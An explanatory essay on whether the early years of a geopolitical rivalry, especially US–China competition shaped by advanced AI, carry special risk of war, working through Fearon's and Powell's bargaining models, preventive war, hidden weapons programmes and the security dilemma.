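# Why the early stages of geopolitical competition are thought especially dangerous: shifting power, unsettled rules and advanced AI

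## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

In international relations, two states are rivals when they treat each other as competitors and expect repeated disputes that could turn violent. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for four decades after 1945, and many observers now see the United States and China the same way. Some scholars argue that a rivalry is most dangerous near its start, because neither government yet knows how far power will shift between them or what the other will tolerate, especially around a new technology that no treaty or habit covers. A government that guesses wrong may end up in a war it never planned. If the two states get through those years, they learn each other's limits, and the chance of war in any one year falls.

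The claim is about the risk in each year. A fifty-year rivalry can be most dangerous per year in its first ten years, even if more than half of its total risk falls in the last forty.

### Recent versions of the claim

In *Confronting Another Axis?*, the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow warned in 2024 that the period of maximum danger for the United States might be the next one to three years, which runs into 2027. He was considering Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and he put the risk of worldwide war at 20 to 30 percent. He shows why a number is safer than a phrase with an example from 1951, when the CIA's analysts agreed that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them polled his colleagues afterwards and found that their private odds ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Zelikow expects trouble soon because America's allies have begun to rearm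 but will need years to finish, so an adversary that expects the new weapons has reason to act before they arrive. He is fairly optimistic about the medium and long term.

Daly and Litwak (2024), in *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China*, write of an "early phase" in which neither Washington nor Beijing shows signs of rethinking its goals. They worry about a lack of experience. American and Soviet negotiators spent the early 1970s working out principles of nuclear parity and mutual deterrence, a process China studied but did not take part in. The competition has also spread to outer space and cyberspace, which they call ungoverned, and AI adds new ways for a crisis to escalate. They say that the risks are increasing, but they don't say that the early phase is the most dangerous.

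Others have applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on where the danger lies, and Sarah Kreps places it in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr also treats stability during the transition to far more capable AI as a growing concern.

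### Three meanings of "early"

These writers use "early" in different senses. It can refer to the age of the rivalry, the age of the technology, or the time since power between the two states began to shift. For the United States and China, these measures put the competition at different stages.

Whether the rivalry between the United States and China is in its early stages depends on when it began. The two countries were allies in the Second World War and enemies in Korea a few years later, but the present rivalry is much younger and has no agreed start date. An interviewer for China Leadership Monitor, a publication on Chinese politics, took the trade war of 2018 as the start of the rupture, which would make it eight years old at the end of 2026. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, said in November 2019 that the two countries were in "the foothills of a Cold War". After Russia's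 invasion of Ukraine, a writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thought they were already nearing the summit. If the count starts with the Korean War, the rivalry is about three-quarters of a century old, with a long lull in the middle, and "early" hardly describes it.

The technology clock starts when an invention gives states something new to fight with or over. Manning (2020), in *Emerging Technologies*, wrote that the world was in the early stages of a technological transformation and that technology usually develops faster than institutions, rules and norms. He also thought machines of near-human general intelligence were unlikely in the foreseeable future. Six years later, that forecast looks poor. By September 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, Xi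 Jinping had warned of a "loss of control" over AI, and Donald Trump had written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's government rejected a slowdown, which a Carnegie scholar told CBS that Beijing sees as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. AI was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House that month. Lonergan (2026) was still posing the question in November, in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

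A power shift is a change in how well each side would do in a war, or in what it could extract by threatening one. If one counts from China's economic rise, the United States and China are well past the start of such a shift. Daly and Litwak call that rise the largest and fastest in history, and add that China is becoming a peer nuclear power and that America's conventional superiority in northeast Asia is eroding. But AI might set off another shift, and nobody knows how large it would be or even which country it would favor. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how either country might gain or lose power as AGI develops. It describes its method as informed speculation, which is probably the most anyone can manage at this point.

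When the danger should be greatest depends on what drives it. If it depends on the age of the rivalry, it should ease as American and Chinese officials gain experience of each other, whatever happens in computing. If it depends on the age of the technology, every invention of military importance puts even old rivals back near the dangerous early stage. If it depends on power, what matters is how much stronger one side expects the other to become, and that expectation can peak as easily in the fortieth year of a rivalry as in the fourth. Zelikow's warning is based on shifting power, since he derives it from the pace of allied rearmament. Kreps ties the danger to the age of a technology. Daly and Litwak appeal to all three explanations, which makes their account plausible but hard to test.

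### Why war needs explaining

Any view about when wars are likely depends on some account of why they happen at all. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that such an account must explain why the two sides failed to reach an agreement beforehand. War takes lives and money from both sides, so whatever division of territory or influence the fighting ends in, both would have done better to agree on that division without fighting. States have conflicting interests and no world government restrains them, but on Fearon's argument this doesn't explain why they fought instead of agreeing.

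Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fought, A would win everything with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize in the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A should accept any settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and B should accept any that gives A less than 0.7, since B then keeps more than 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both of them than fighting.

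This interval is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war. In Fearon's notation it runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the costs of war to A and B. Its width is the sum of the costs, here 0.2, so p affects only where the range lies. If A grows stronger and its chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves up to 0.7–0.9 but stays the same width. B has to concede more than before, but it still loses less by conceding than by fighting, so a change in power does not by itself produce a war.

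The result needs three assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win, even if the two governments disagree about what it is. Leaders must not prefer an even chance of winning everything to a sure half share, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. And they must be able to divide the prize, or to make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Divisibility looks the weakest of the three, since a throne or a holy city is hard to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that even when the prize can't be divided, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, and that the difficulty is getting them to keep to one.

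That leaves two ways for bargaining between rational governments to fail. In a commitment problem, a deal collapses because a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself not to use that strength. In a private information problem, each state knows things about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. Each has reason to bluff about them, so talking may not reveal which settlements the other would accept. Arguments about shifting power rest mainly on commitment problems, while those about young rivalries and new technologies rest mainly on private information.

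Fearon's theory does not cover every cause of war. He grants that leaders may be irrational, or may enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm, but he sets both possibilities aside. Either could lead to war in an early crisis without a failure of bargaining in his sense.

### Kinds of attack, miscalculation and norms

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Stalin reasoned this way about the United States in a 1950 letter to Mao, quoted by Zelikow: "If a war is inevitable, then let it be waged now". He did not want to wait until Japan had recovered as an American ally. A preemptive attack, by contrast, answers a strike that the attacker believes is only days or hours away. A preventive attacker is looking years ahead and may well accept that its rival has no present plan to fight.

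An advantage in striking first can remove every stable settlement, which a change in power alone cannot do. If the costs are still 0.1 each, but A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and only 0.45 when B does, A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.65. B will keep the peace only if A gets at most 0.55, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this pure case has caused many wars. European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but they had all been living at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other disputes harder to settle.

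Miscalculation means acting on a wrong estimate of a rival's strength, intentions or limits. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his own side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Together the two estimates come to well over 100%, so at least one of them was too high. Russia refused to compromise because it believed Japan would not dare to fight. Japan then attacked. Japan could hardly have corrected Russia's mistake by announcing how good its army was. The Russians would have had no reason to believe the announcement, and explaining the war plan convincingly would have helped them defeat it.

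The Russian error was partly about strength. Errors about limits, by contrast, depend on norms, which are shared expectations about acceptable conduct, whether written into an agreement or only observed in practice. Without a norm to distinguish routine acts from provocations, a government has to guess whether an intruder in its military network is collecting intelligence or preparing an attack, and the intruder has to guess how the victim will interpret the intrusion. The guessing is worse under a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Fearon does not think the security dilemma causes war by itself, since two frightened states can still bargain. For war to follow, something must also stop them from finding a deal or trusting it.

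### Where the views divide

If ignorance is the main cause of war, wars should cluster in the early years of a rivalry and become rarer as the rivals learn about each other. In line with this, Powell cites Fearon's finding that private information may explain the early phases of some civil wars, but that after a few years of combat each side usually understands the other's capabilities and resolve. Rivals at peace learn this far more slowly, if at all. Learning can also lead to war. Powell points out that Britain grew surer of Hitler's aims during 1939 and decided to fight because of what it had learned. In an interview for the Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026), the historian Odd Arne Westad compares the present with the years before 1914 rather than with the Cold War. The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026), a summary of his new book, describes the Cold War as dangerous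 at times but more stable and predictable overall than today's world. If Westad is right, the crises of 1945 to 1962 are a poor guide to what the United States and China face.

There is even less agreement on whether unsettled rules cause escalation. They leave more room for misreading, but a government that does not know its rival's limits may also act more cautiously. Manning's remark that technology usually develops faster than the rules poses a problem for the claim. If most such gaps have passed without a great-power war, a gap alone cannot be enough to start one. The years in which states operated in space, in computer networks and with drones under few agreed rules offer some evidence on this.

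The remaining dispute is whether AI shifts power enough to matter. In a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or shield itself from one. On that view, even a huge lead in AI leaves both countries able to destroy each other, so the fear of falling behind is a poor reason for war. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that expects its rival to neutralise its nuclear forces has an equally strong motive for a preventive attack whether or not it is right.

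## The case from shifting power

An expected shift in power can lead to war, whereas one that has already happened still leaves settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The state that is about to lose ground can still fight at today's odds, and its rival cannot commit to keep offering terms that reflect those odds once it is stronger. Fearon showed that this problem can cause war even when both governments agree on how strong each of them is, how strong each will become and what fighting would cost.

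Power transition theory, popularised as the "Thucydides Trap", also links war to shifting power. Fearon's argument, however, depends on how fast power shifts, whether or not the rising state is close to catching up.

### How large a shift is enough

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and each values next year's prize at d = 0.9 times this year's. Holding the prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − d) = 10. If the declining state fights this year, it wins the whole prize for good with probability p = 0.6. From next year, its chance of winning drops to p − D and stays there. War also brings it a one-time loss of c, initially set to 1.

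Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state makes all the later offers, so it will concede just enough to prevent a war next year. That is what the declining state could get by fighting then, or (0.6 − D) × 10 − 1 = 5 − 10D. The most the rising state can do to prevent war this year is hand over this year's entire prize, which is worth 1. The best peaceful outcome for the declining state is therefore 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 10D) = 5.5 − 9D. This is less than 5 when D is above about 0.056, so the declining state prefers war even if its chances would fall only from 60 percent to 54 percent.

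In general, the declining state fights when

p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max[0, (p − D)/(1 − d) − c].

The zero is there because the worst a rival can do is leave the declining state with nothing. If war costs 3, fighting now is worth 3 and the best peace is worth 3.7 − 9D, so fighting is better only if the shift, D, exceeds about 0.078. If war costs 5, fighting now is worth 1. The rising state can match that by giving up the prize for a single year, so no shift is large enough to cause war. Fearon's published condition gives the same two thresholds but leaves out the zero, so it wrongly predicts some wars when fighting costs this much.

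With a larger shift, the bargaining fails. Let D be 0.2 and c be 1 again. The declining state can get 5 by fighting. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 this year and a future worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is 1.3 less in total. The rising state may well be willing to make up the difference out of its later gains, since a war would be costly for it too. But both governments know that next year it will be able to hold its rival to 3, and that it will do so.

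Fearon says the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, so it may fight even if it does not expect an attack. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States fought after Iraq seized Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would have had great influence over the price of oil, though it would not have invaded the United States. Fearon also points out that the declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would have no reason to fight now.

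### What the threshold depends on

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In the example, a drop of 0.2 in one year causes a war. The same drop spread over four yearly steps of 0.05 does not, because each step is below that year's threshold, which starts at 0.056 and rises as the declining state weakens. Most economic growth shifts power slowly by this standard, but a new weapon may shift it quickly.

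Patience makes war more likely because a patient government cares about the many years in which it will be weak. A government that valued each year half as much as the one before would value the whole future stream at 2, and a war with a 60 percent chance of success would be worth 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 to it. Receiving the prize for one year would easily be enough to keep it from fighting. Present strength also makes war more likely. A state with a 90 percent chance of winning today will fight over a shift of only 0.022, because a year's worth of concessions is small compared with what it expects to win.

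The prediction of war depends most on the assumption about who makes the later offers. Powell derived a stricter condition for war by considering the most that the rising state could credibly leave to its rival. He compared the shift in one period with the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each state receives what it could secure by fighting. In the example, if war costs each side 1, it is worth 5 to the declining state and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the rising one. The whole stream is worth 10, so the surplus is 2. Bargaining must fail if the value of war to the rising state, with next year's value discounted, grows by more than 2, which requires D to exceed about 0.256.

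| Cost of war to each state | Shift needed if the rising state makes all later offers | Shift needed if the declining state makes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.078 | none is large enough |
| 5 | none is large enough | none is large enough |

When war costs 1, a shift above 0.256 leads to war however the two states bargain. Between 0.056 and 0.256, war depends on whether the declining state can keep some of the gains from peace after it has weakened. It might do so if it has allies or controls something the rising state needs. The result that a six-point drop causes a war therefore comes from an extreme case, in which the rising state dictates all the later terms even though it is still weaker.

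Whether a shift in power causes war also depends on the kind of damage war does. A one-time loss matters less as governments become more patient, because they weigh it against a more valuable future. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that fighting permanently destroys part of the prize. If it destroys a tenth, and the declining state makes the later offers, the shift has to exceed 0.11 to cause war, even for very patient governments, and no shift is large enough if it destroys half. Two states that could wreck each other with nuclear weapons are surely closer to the case where war destroys half, unless one of them believes that the coming shift will remove its ability to retaliate, or that it can strike without starting a full war.

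Finally, the winner in the example keeps the prize for good, but few preventive attacks are so decisive. Bombing a weapons plant may only set a programme back by a few years and persuade the target to build the next plant underground. The attacker would then face the same decision again. A short delay is worth much less than the 5 units at stake in the example.

### When the programme is hidden

In Fearon's example, neither state chooses the shift in power, which might come from faster economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government chooses. If its rival can observe the investment, the danger of war largely disappears. Suppose a weak state considers building a nuclear weapon, and a stronger one can see everything it does. If the weapon would shift power enough to justify a preventive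 attack, the stronger state will attack soon after work begins. The weaker state expects this and doesn't begin. The threat of attack is most believable for the weapons that would shift power most, so it deters states from building them.

This no longer holds when the work is secret. A state that thinks it can finish a weapon before anyone notices may try to present it as a fait accompli. Its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapons programme exists.

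A simplified version of the problem shows how little evidence a state may need before it attacks. Suppose a stronger state suspects a weaker one of secretly building a weapon. It would lose 2 by attacking, which would certainly stop any programme, and 10 if the suspect finished a weapon. Attacking is the better choice if it puts the chance of a programme above 20 percent. The suspect can't arm more often than that without making an attack certain. It also can't settle on never arming, because the stronger state would then have no reason to attack, and a secret programme would be safe. In equilibrium, the suspect arms 20 percent of the time, the stronger state sometimes attacks, and four out of five attacks made without further evidence hit a country that has no programme. A state that expects an easy victory will attack on weaker evidence. If its loss from attacking drops to 1, the suspect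 arms 10 percent of the time and nine out of ten such attacks are mistaken.

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had run a nuclear weapons programme before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors afterwards, so Washington could not easily rule out a secret revival. Because Washington also expected to win quickly, even a modest chance of a nuclear-armed Iraq could make war look worthwhile. The lack of clear evidence was not very reassuring, because a well-hidden programme would leave little. After the invasion, American investigators found no active nuclear programme.

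The theory explains the attack on an unarmed target well, but so does the simpler explanation that the Bush administration misread or overstated its intelligence. The theory is less able to explain the months before the invasion. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and by March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency was reporting no sign of a revived nuclear programme. That should have made a government weighing probabilities less willing to attack, unless it believed, as some officials did, that inspectors could not find what Iraq was hiding. It isn't clear how much evidence would have changed those officials' minds.

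### When the weapon will be ready

A state may know that a rival has a nuclear programme but not how soon it will produce a weapon. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that invests in such a programme while another gets only imperfect information about its effort and progress. Without an agreement to stop the programme, the second state watches and puts off an attack until the weapon seems imminent, because war is costly and the programme may stall by itself.

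A state watching a rival's weapons programme can become more alarmed even when it learns nothing new. Consider a programme with two hurdles to clear. In each year of work it has a 30 percent chance of clearing the first, and in each year after that a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon. An observer who knows only that work is under way should put the chance that the programme has cleared the first hurdle at 30 percent after one year, 63 percent after three and 79 percent after five. If the observer would attack at 75 percent, it attacks in the fifth year without any new evidence. If the chances are reversed, so that the first hurdle has the 10 percent chance and the second the 30 percent, the estimate never rises above a third and the observer keeps waiting, because a programme that had cleared the first hurdle would probably have produced a weapon by then.

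The outcome therefore depends a good deal on chance. The programme may succeed sooner than expected, before the observer has attacked. Intelligence may show that the weapon is close and trigger an attack, or show that the work is still rudimentary and end a crisis. Sometimes the observer attacks a programme that was making no progress. Bas and Coe call this a mistaken preventive war, though the decision may have been reasonable given what the attacker knew. They say that the historical evidence matches their model's predictions and contradicts earlier studies. Israel's air strikes on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian one in 2007 fit the pattern of waiting until a programme has reached a dangerous stage.

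This argument implies that the danger is greatest late in a weapon's development, before the weapon has any effect on the balance of power. A state that can wait will usually tolerate the first years of a rival's programme, but the risk of attack rises as the weapon nears completion. Once the weapon exists and has had its full effect on the balance of power, the motive for preventive attack is gone. If a technology takes twenty years to mature, much of that time might be fairly safe.

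### The leader's temptation and the laggard's

In most of these cases, a weaker state is catching up with a stronger one, and the stronger state is tempted to use its advantage before it fades. The weaker state can also be tempted to act early if it expects the gap to widen. A country behind in AI, for example, might expect the leader eventually to dictate terms or shut it out of the technology altogether. The weaker state is then the one in decline, and its chances of winning, however poor, are better now than they will be later.

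In the worked example, a leader with a 60 percent chance of winning goes to war over a shift in power of more than 0.056 if its losses from war equal 1. A laggard with a 40 percent chance goes to war over a shift of more than 0.078. The laggard's threshold is slightly higher because holding the prize for a year is more attractive, compared with fighting, to a state that would probably lose the war.

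If the two governments agree about the future, though, only one of them can be in decline, since any rise in one side's chance of winning lowers the other's. Both can be tempted at once only if they expect different things. Suppose the leader thinks its chance will fall from 60 to 50 percent, while the laggard thinks its own will fall from 40 to 30 percent. At least one of them is wrong, but both expect a shift of 0.1, which is above either threshold. Such disagreement is easy when nobody has yet used a technology in war, because the leader focuses on how quickly its methods could leak while the laggard focuses on how much it still can't do.

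Uncertainty about future power can lead to war even when both sides share the same estimates, because a small chance of a huge shift can matter as much as a certain but moderate one. Take the declining state in the example, with its 60 percent chance of winning and a war cost of 1. Suppose the balance of power will probably stay the same next year, but there is a one-in-eight chance that an invention will leave the state with no hope of winning. Even if it gets the whole prize this year, the expected value of waiting is 1 + 0.9 × 7/8 × 5, or about 4.94. Fighting now is worth 5, so the state fights, even though there was a seven-in-eight chance that the balance would not have changed.

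A year later it would have no reason to fight in either case. If the invention had failed, the balance of power would not have changed, and if it had succeeded, a preventive attack would come too late. Attacking is tempting only while the shift is still to come and its size is unknown. This is the shifting-power argument's best reason for expecting danger early in a technology's life.

But uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Suppose the declining state will learn next year whether the invention works, and will have time to attack before its rival can use it. Then it loses nothing by waiting, because it can still fight at the same odds if the invention works, and it avoids a needless war if it doesn't. Uncertainty is a reason to attack now only if the shift might be complete before anyone outside the programme notices it. Both of the later models are consistent with this. In Debs and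 Monteiro's model there is peace when a programme is fully visible, and in Bas and Coe's the observer waits as long as it thinks it has time.

States have the least time to act when striking first brings an advantage. Powell treats this advantage as a power shift caused by waiting, because a state that holds its fire gives its rival the chance to strike first, and its own prospects become those of a defender. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the choice in the same terms. A leading state whose superiority depends on surprise could lose most of it within hours, so it would not have years to collect better intelligence.

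### Could the rising state slow down or pay now?

If both governments understand the danger, the rising state has a strong incentive to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. It could make concessions now or hold back its own growth. Fearon accepts that it has these incentives, and they prevent some of the wars his model would otherwise predict.

In the model, concessions may not be enough to prevent war. When D is 0.2, the declining state is still 1.3 short after receiving everything the two sides can divide this year. The rising state would have to add something that keeps its value, such as territory. Fearon notes that in the European balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, which reduced the shift in power. Such a transfer can also create a new shift in the opposite direction. In 1939 Finland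 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, in large part because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that, in Fearon's view, both had wanted to avoid. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states can go on trading concessions without a war. The problem remains when a small transfer, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance a lot.

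Slowing down is, in theory, the better remedy. If the shift of 0.2 is spread over four years, the example has a peaceful solution. The rising state gives its rival 95 percent of the prize in the first year, then 90, 85 and 80 percent, and 30 percent every year after that. Those are odd terms, and a rising power's public might not accept them for long. The rising state must also be able to control the pace of the shift. A government can delay a weapons programme, but it can't easily delay the growth of its whole economy, and it may not know in advance which line of research will produce a breakthrough. And its rival must be able to see the slowdown, or it won't be reassured.

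Even when both sides could verify compliance with a deal, they may not make one in time. In a related paper, Bas and Coe argue that governments can agree to stop a nuclear programme only if costly conflict would follow without an agreement, and that they are most likely to agree either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when success seems near. An early deal is backed only by sanctions, while a late one is backed by the threat of immediate conflict but must offer the state pursuing the programme better terms. A state that expects those terms later will refuse the early deal and keep working, so both sides can miss the safer time to settle.

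The commitment problem partly explains the crisis of 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military power, chiefly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doesn't claim that the preventive motive alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of the future made them more willing to risk war, but other causes, such as private information, were also necessary.

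In Fearon's model, the rivals have conflicting aims and each knows what the other wants. Real governments are often unsure of a rival's aims, and this uncertainty may make war less likely. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's interests conflict with its own. The declining state responds with limited containment, short of war. Containment gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, that evidence is enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. Such a war is rational only when the declining state knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own.

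Containment has to be paid for every year, however, and Powell shows that this expense can lead to war even without a shift in power. A state may prefer to fight a war that would remove the threat if it expects that war to cost less than decades of deterrence. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". This pressure need not be greatest at the start of a rivalry and could well grow as years of heavy military spending add up.

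## The case from unknown capabilities and unsettled rules

A shift in power can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other, but the other argument for early danger depends on what rivals don't know. Soon after a rivalry begins or a new technology is invented, neither side has seen the other's new weapons used in war or learned from experience which acts the other will answer with force. On this view, two states could fight in one of their first crises even if their relative strength isn't changing, over a dispute they would have settled peacefully had it arisen thirty years later.

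### A bargain with a hidden weapon

Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 1 and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. B may have a working new system, perhaps one that can find A's submarines. B would win a war with probability 0.3 without the system and 0.6 with it. Only B knows whether it has the system. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

Fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B without the system and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 with it, and B accepts any offer worth at least as much as fighting. A therefore has two sensible choices. It can offer 0.5, which B will accept in either case, and keep 0.5 for itself. Or it can offer 0.2, which B will accept only if it lacks the system. A keeps 0.8 if B accepts, but if B has the system there is a war, which is worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A.

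Let q be the probability, in A's judgment, that B has the system. The low offer is worth

0.8(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.8 − 0.5q

to A, which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6. When q is 0.4, the low offer is worth 0.6. A does better to make it, and in doing so accepts a 40 percent chance of war. A hasn't reasoned badly. It has taken a gamble that pays on average, and if its estimate is sound, two in five such crises end in a war that neither side would have fought had A known what B had.

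The cutoff of 0.6 is g/(g + C), where g is the difference between what B would hold out for with the system and without it (here 0.3), and C is the combined cost of war (here 0.2). A gambles when q is below the cutoff. If the system raised B's chance of winning only from 0.3 to 0.35, the cutoff would be 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, and an A that put q at 0.4 would make the generous offer. A would also make that offer if the system had its original effect but war cost each side 0.3, because the cutoff would then be a third. Ignorance is therefore most dangerous when a weapon could make a large difference and the cost of war is fairly low.

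### Why B can't just tell A

B would often like A to know that it has the system. But if A believed B, a B without the system would make the same claim and get 0.5 instead of 0.2, so A ignores the claim. Letting A raise its offer after a refusal doesn't solve the problem either, because a B without the system would then also have a reason to refuse.

Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans for Serbia. Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders knew he would have had reason to say so even if he were bluffing. The German chancellor was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria, and so avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.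 Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for the other governments to back down. The crisis is good evidence that bluffing hides what states will fight for, but weaker evidence that the problem belongs to the early years of a rivalry, since these governments had dealt with one another for decades.

B might prove its strength by demonstrating the system. In the example this gains it nothing, because A makes the only offer and will concede no more than B could get by fighting. If the two instead split the savings from avoiding war, B could get 0.6 by proving its strength, compared with 0.5 from a war in which the system comes as a surprise. But a demonstration may also show A how to defeat the system. If that cut B's chance of winning to below 0.5, B would do better to keep the system secret and fight. Such a drop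 is more likely with a new weapon, which may work only because nobody has yet looked for a defence against it.

States can also show that they are serious by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing soldiers abroad or making public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon. These acts are informative only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to copy them, often because they carry a real risk of war. A government may therefore have to make war more likely in order to show its rival which settlements would prevent it.

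### Disagreeing about weapons nobody has used

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in 1973 that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If each side expects to win, each demands more than half of the prize, and there may be no split that both would accept. On Blainey's account, a new weapon is dangerous until both sides have learned what it can do, either through a war or through long observation.

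Fearon accepts part of this. Blainey attributed such disagreements to national moods and self-deception, but Fearon replies that rational governments could also disagree, though only if each knew something the other didn't. With the same information, they should reach the same estimate. Fearon also finds it entirely plausible that war is so complicated that competent analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions. He sets this possibility aside because his subject is war between fully rational states.

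Ignorance about capabilities is hard to set aside when a technology is new. Before anyone has used a weapon in a war, its owner may not know how well it will work, or whether its own commanders can use it well. Two governments could share all their files and still disagree about this. Such ignorance fits the early-danger claim better than secrecy does, because it tends to fade as evidence comes in, whereas states always have secrets and can gain new ones with every project.

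Fearon also shows that war can start even when both sides agree about their relative strength. In the worked example, if A knew B's exact chance of winning but not how much B cares about the prize, A would still be tempted to offer too little. He lists several wars that others have explained this way. In 1950, North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend South Korea, and the United States then misjudged whether China would defend the North. The Cold War was only a few years old, and neither side had much of a record for the other to go by.

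A short record also makes concessions more damaging. Fearon notes that a leader may choose a destructive war if giving way would persuade other states that the leader is reluctant to fight, and that some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. At the start of a long rivalry, a reputation for giving way could hurt a government in every later dispute, so it may fight over something it would have conceded if it expected few further disputes.

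### When defence looks like attack

The states discussed so far each wanted more of a prize, but *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines states that may want only to keep what they have. Because of the security dilemma, these states can still threaten one another. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its sea lanes open, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis considers the British half right. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked how their own navy looked to Germany.

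How bad the problem gets depends on whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land than to defend one's own, and on whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also allow it to attack. Together, these two conditions give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive arms look like offensive ones** | Even a peaceful state arms like an aggressor and has reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | States still alarm each other, but each can be fairly safe. Most periods of history come closest to this case. |
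| **Defensive arms look different** | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but aggression may pay. Preparations for an attack give some warning. | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and aggressors give themselves away. |

A technology that serves many purposes probably starts in the top row, because a rival can't infer much from a state's having it. AI looks like a strong case. In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that its civilian and military applications are deeply integrated and often function identically. This differs slightly from Jervis's distinction, but the effect is similar. A large new computing centre could be used for drug discovery, network defence or war planning, and it would look much the same from outside.

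It is harder to tell whether a new technology favours attack or defence, and governments have often got it wrong. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century persuaded Europe's leaders that attack had the advantage. In 1914 they rushed to strike first, but trenches and machine guns stopped their armies. Jervis thinks that Europe would have been in the safest of the four cases before the war if its leaders had understood their own weapons. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that new anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given the advantage back to defence. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis was unwilling to give a firm verdict five years after the fighting.

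When a technology is new, governments can't tell whether a rival means to use it for attack or defense, and no one knows which of the two it favors. A government that fears the worst will act as if it favors attack, and its rival will think that government is preparing to attack. This is probably the best argument for expecting ignorance to cause early crises between states that both want peace.

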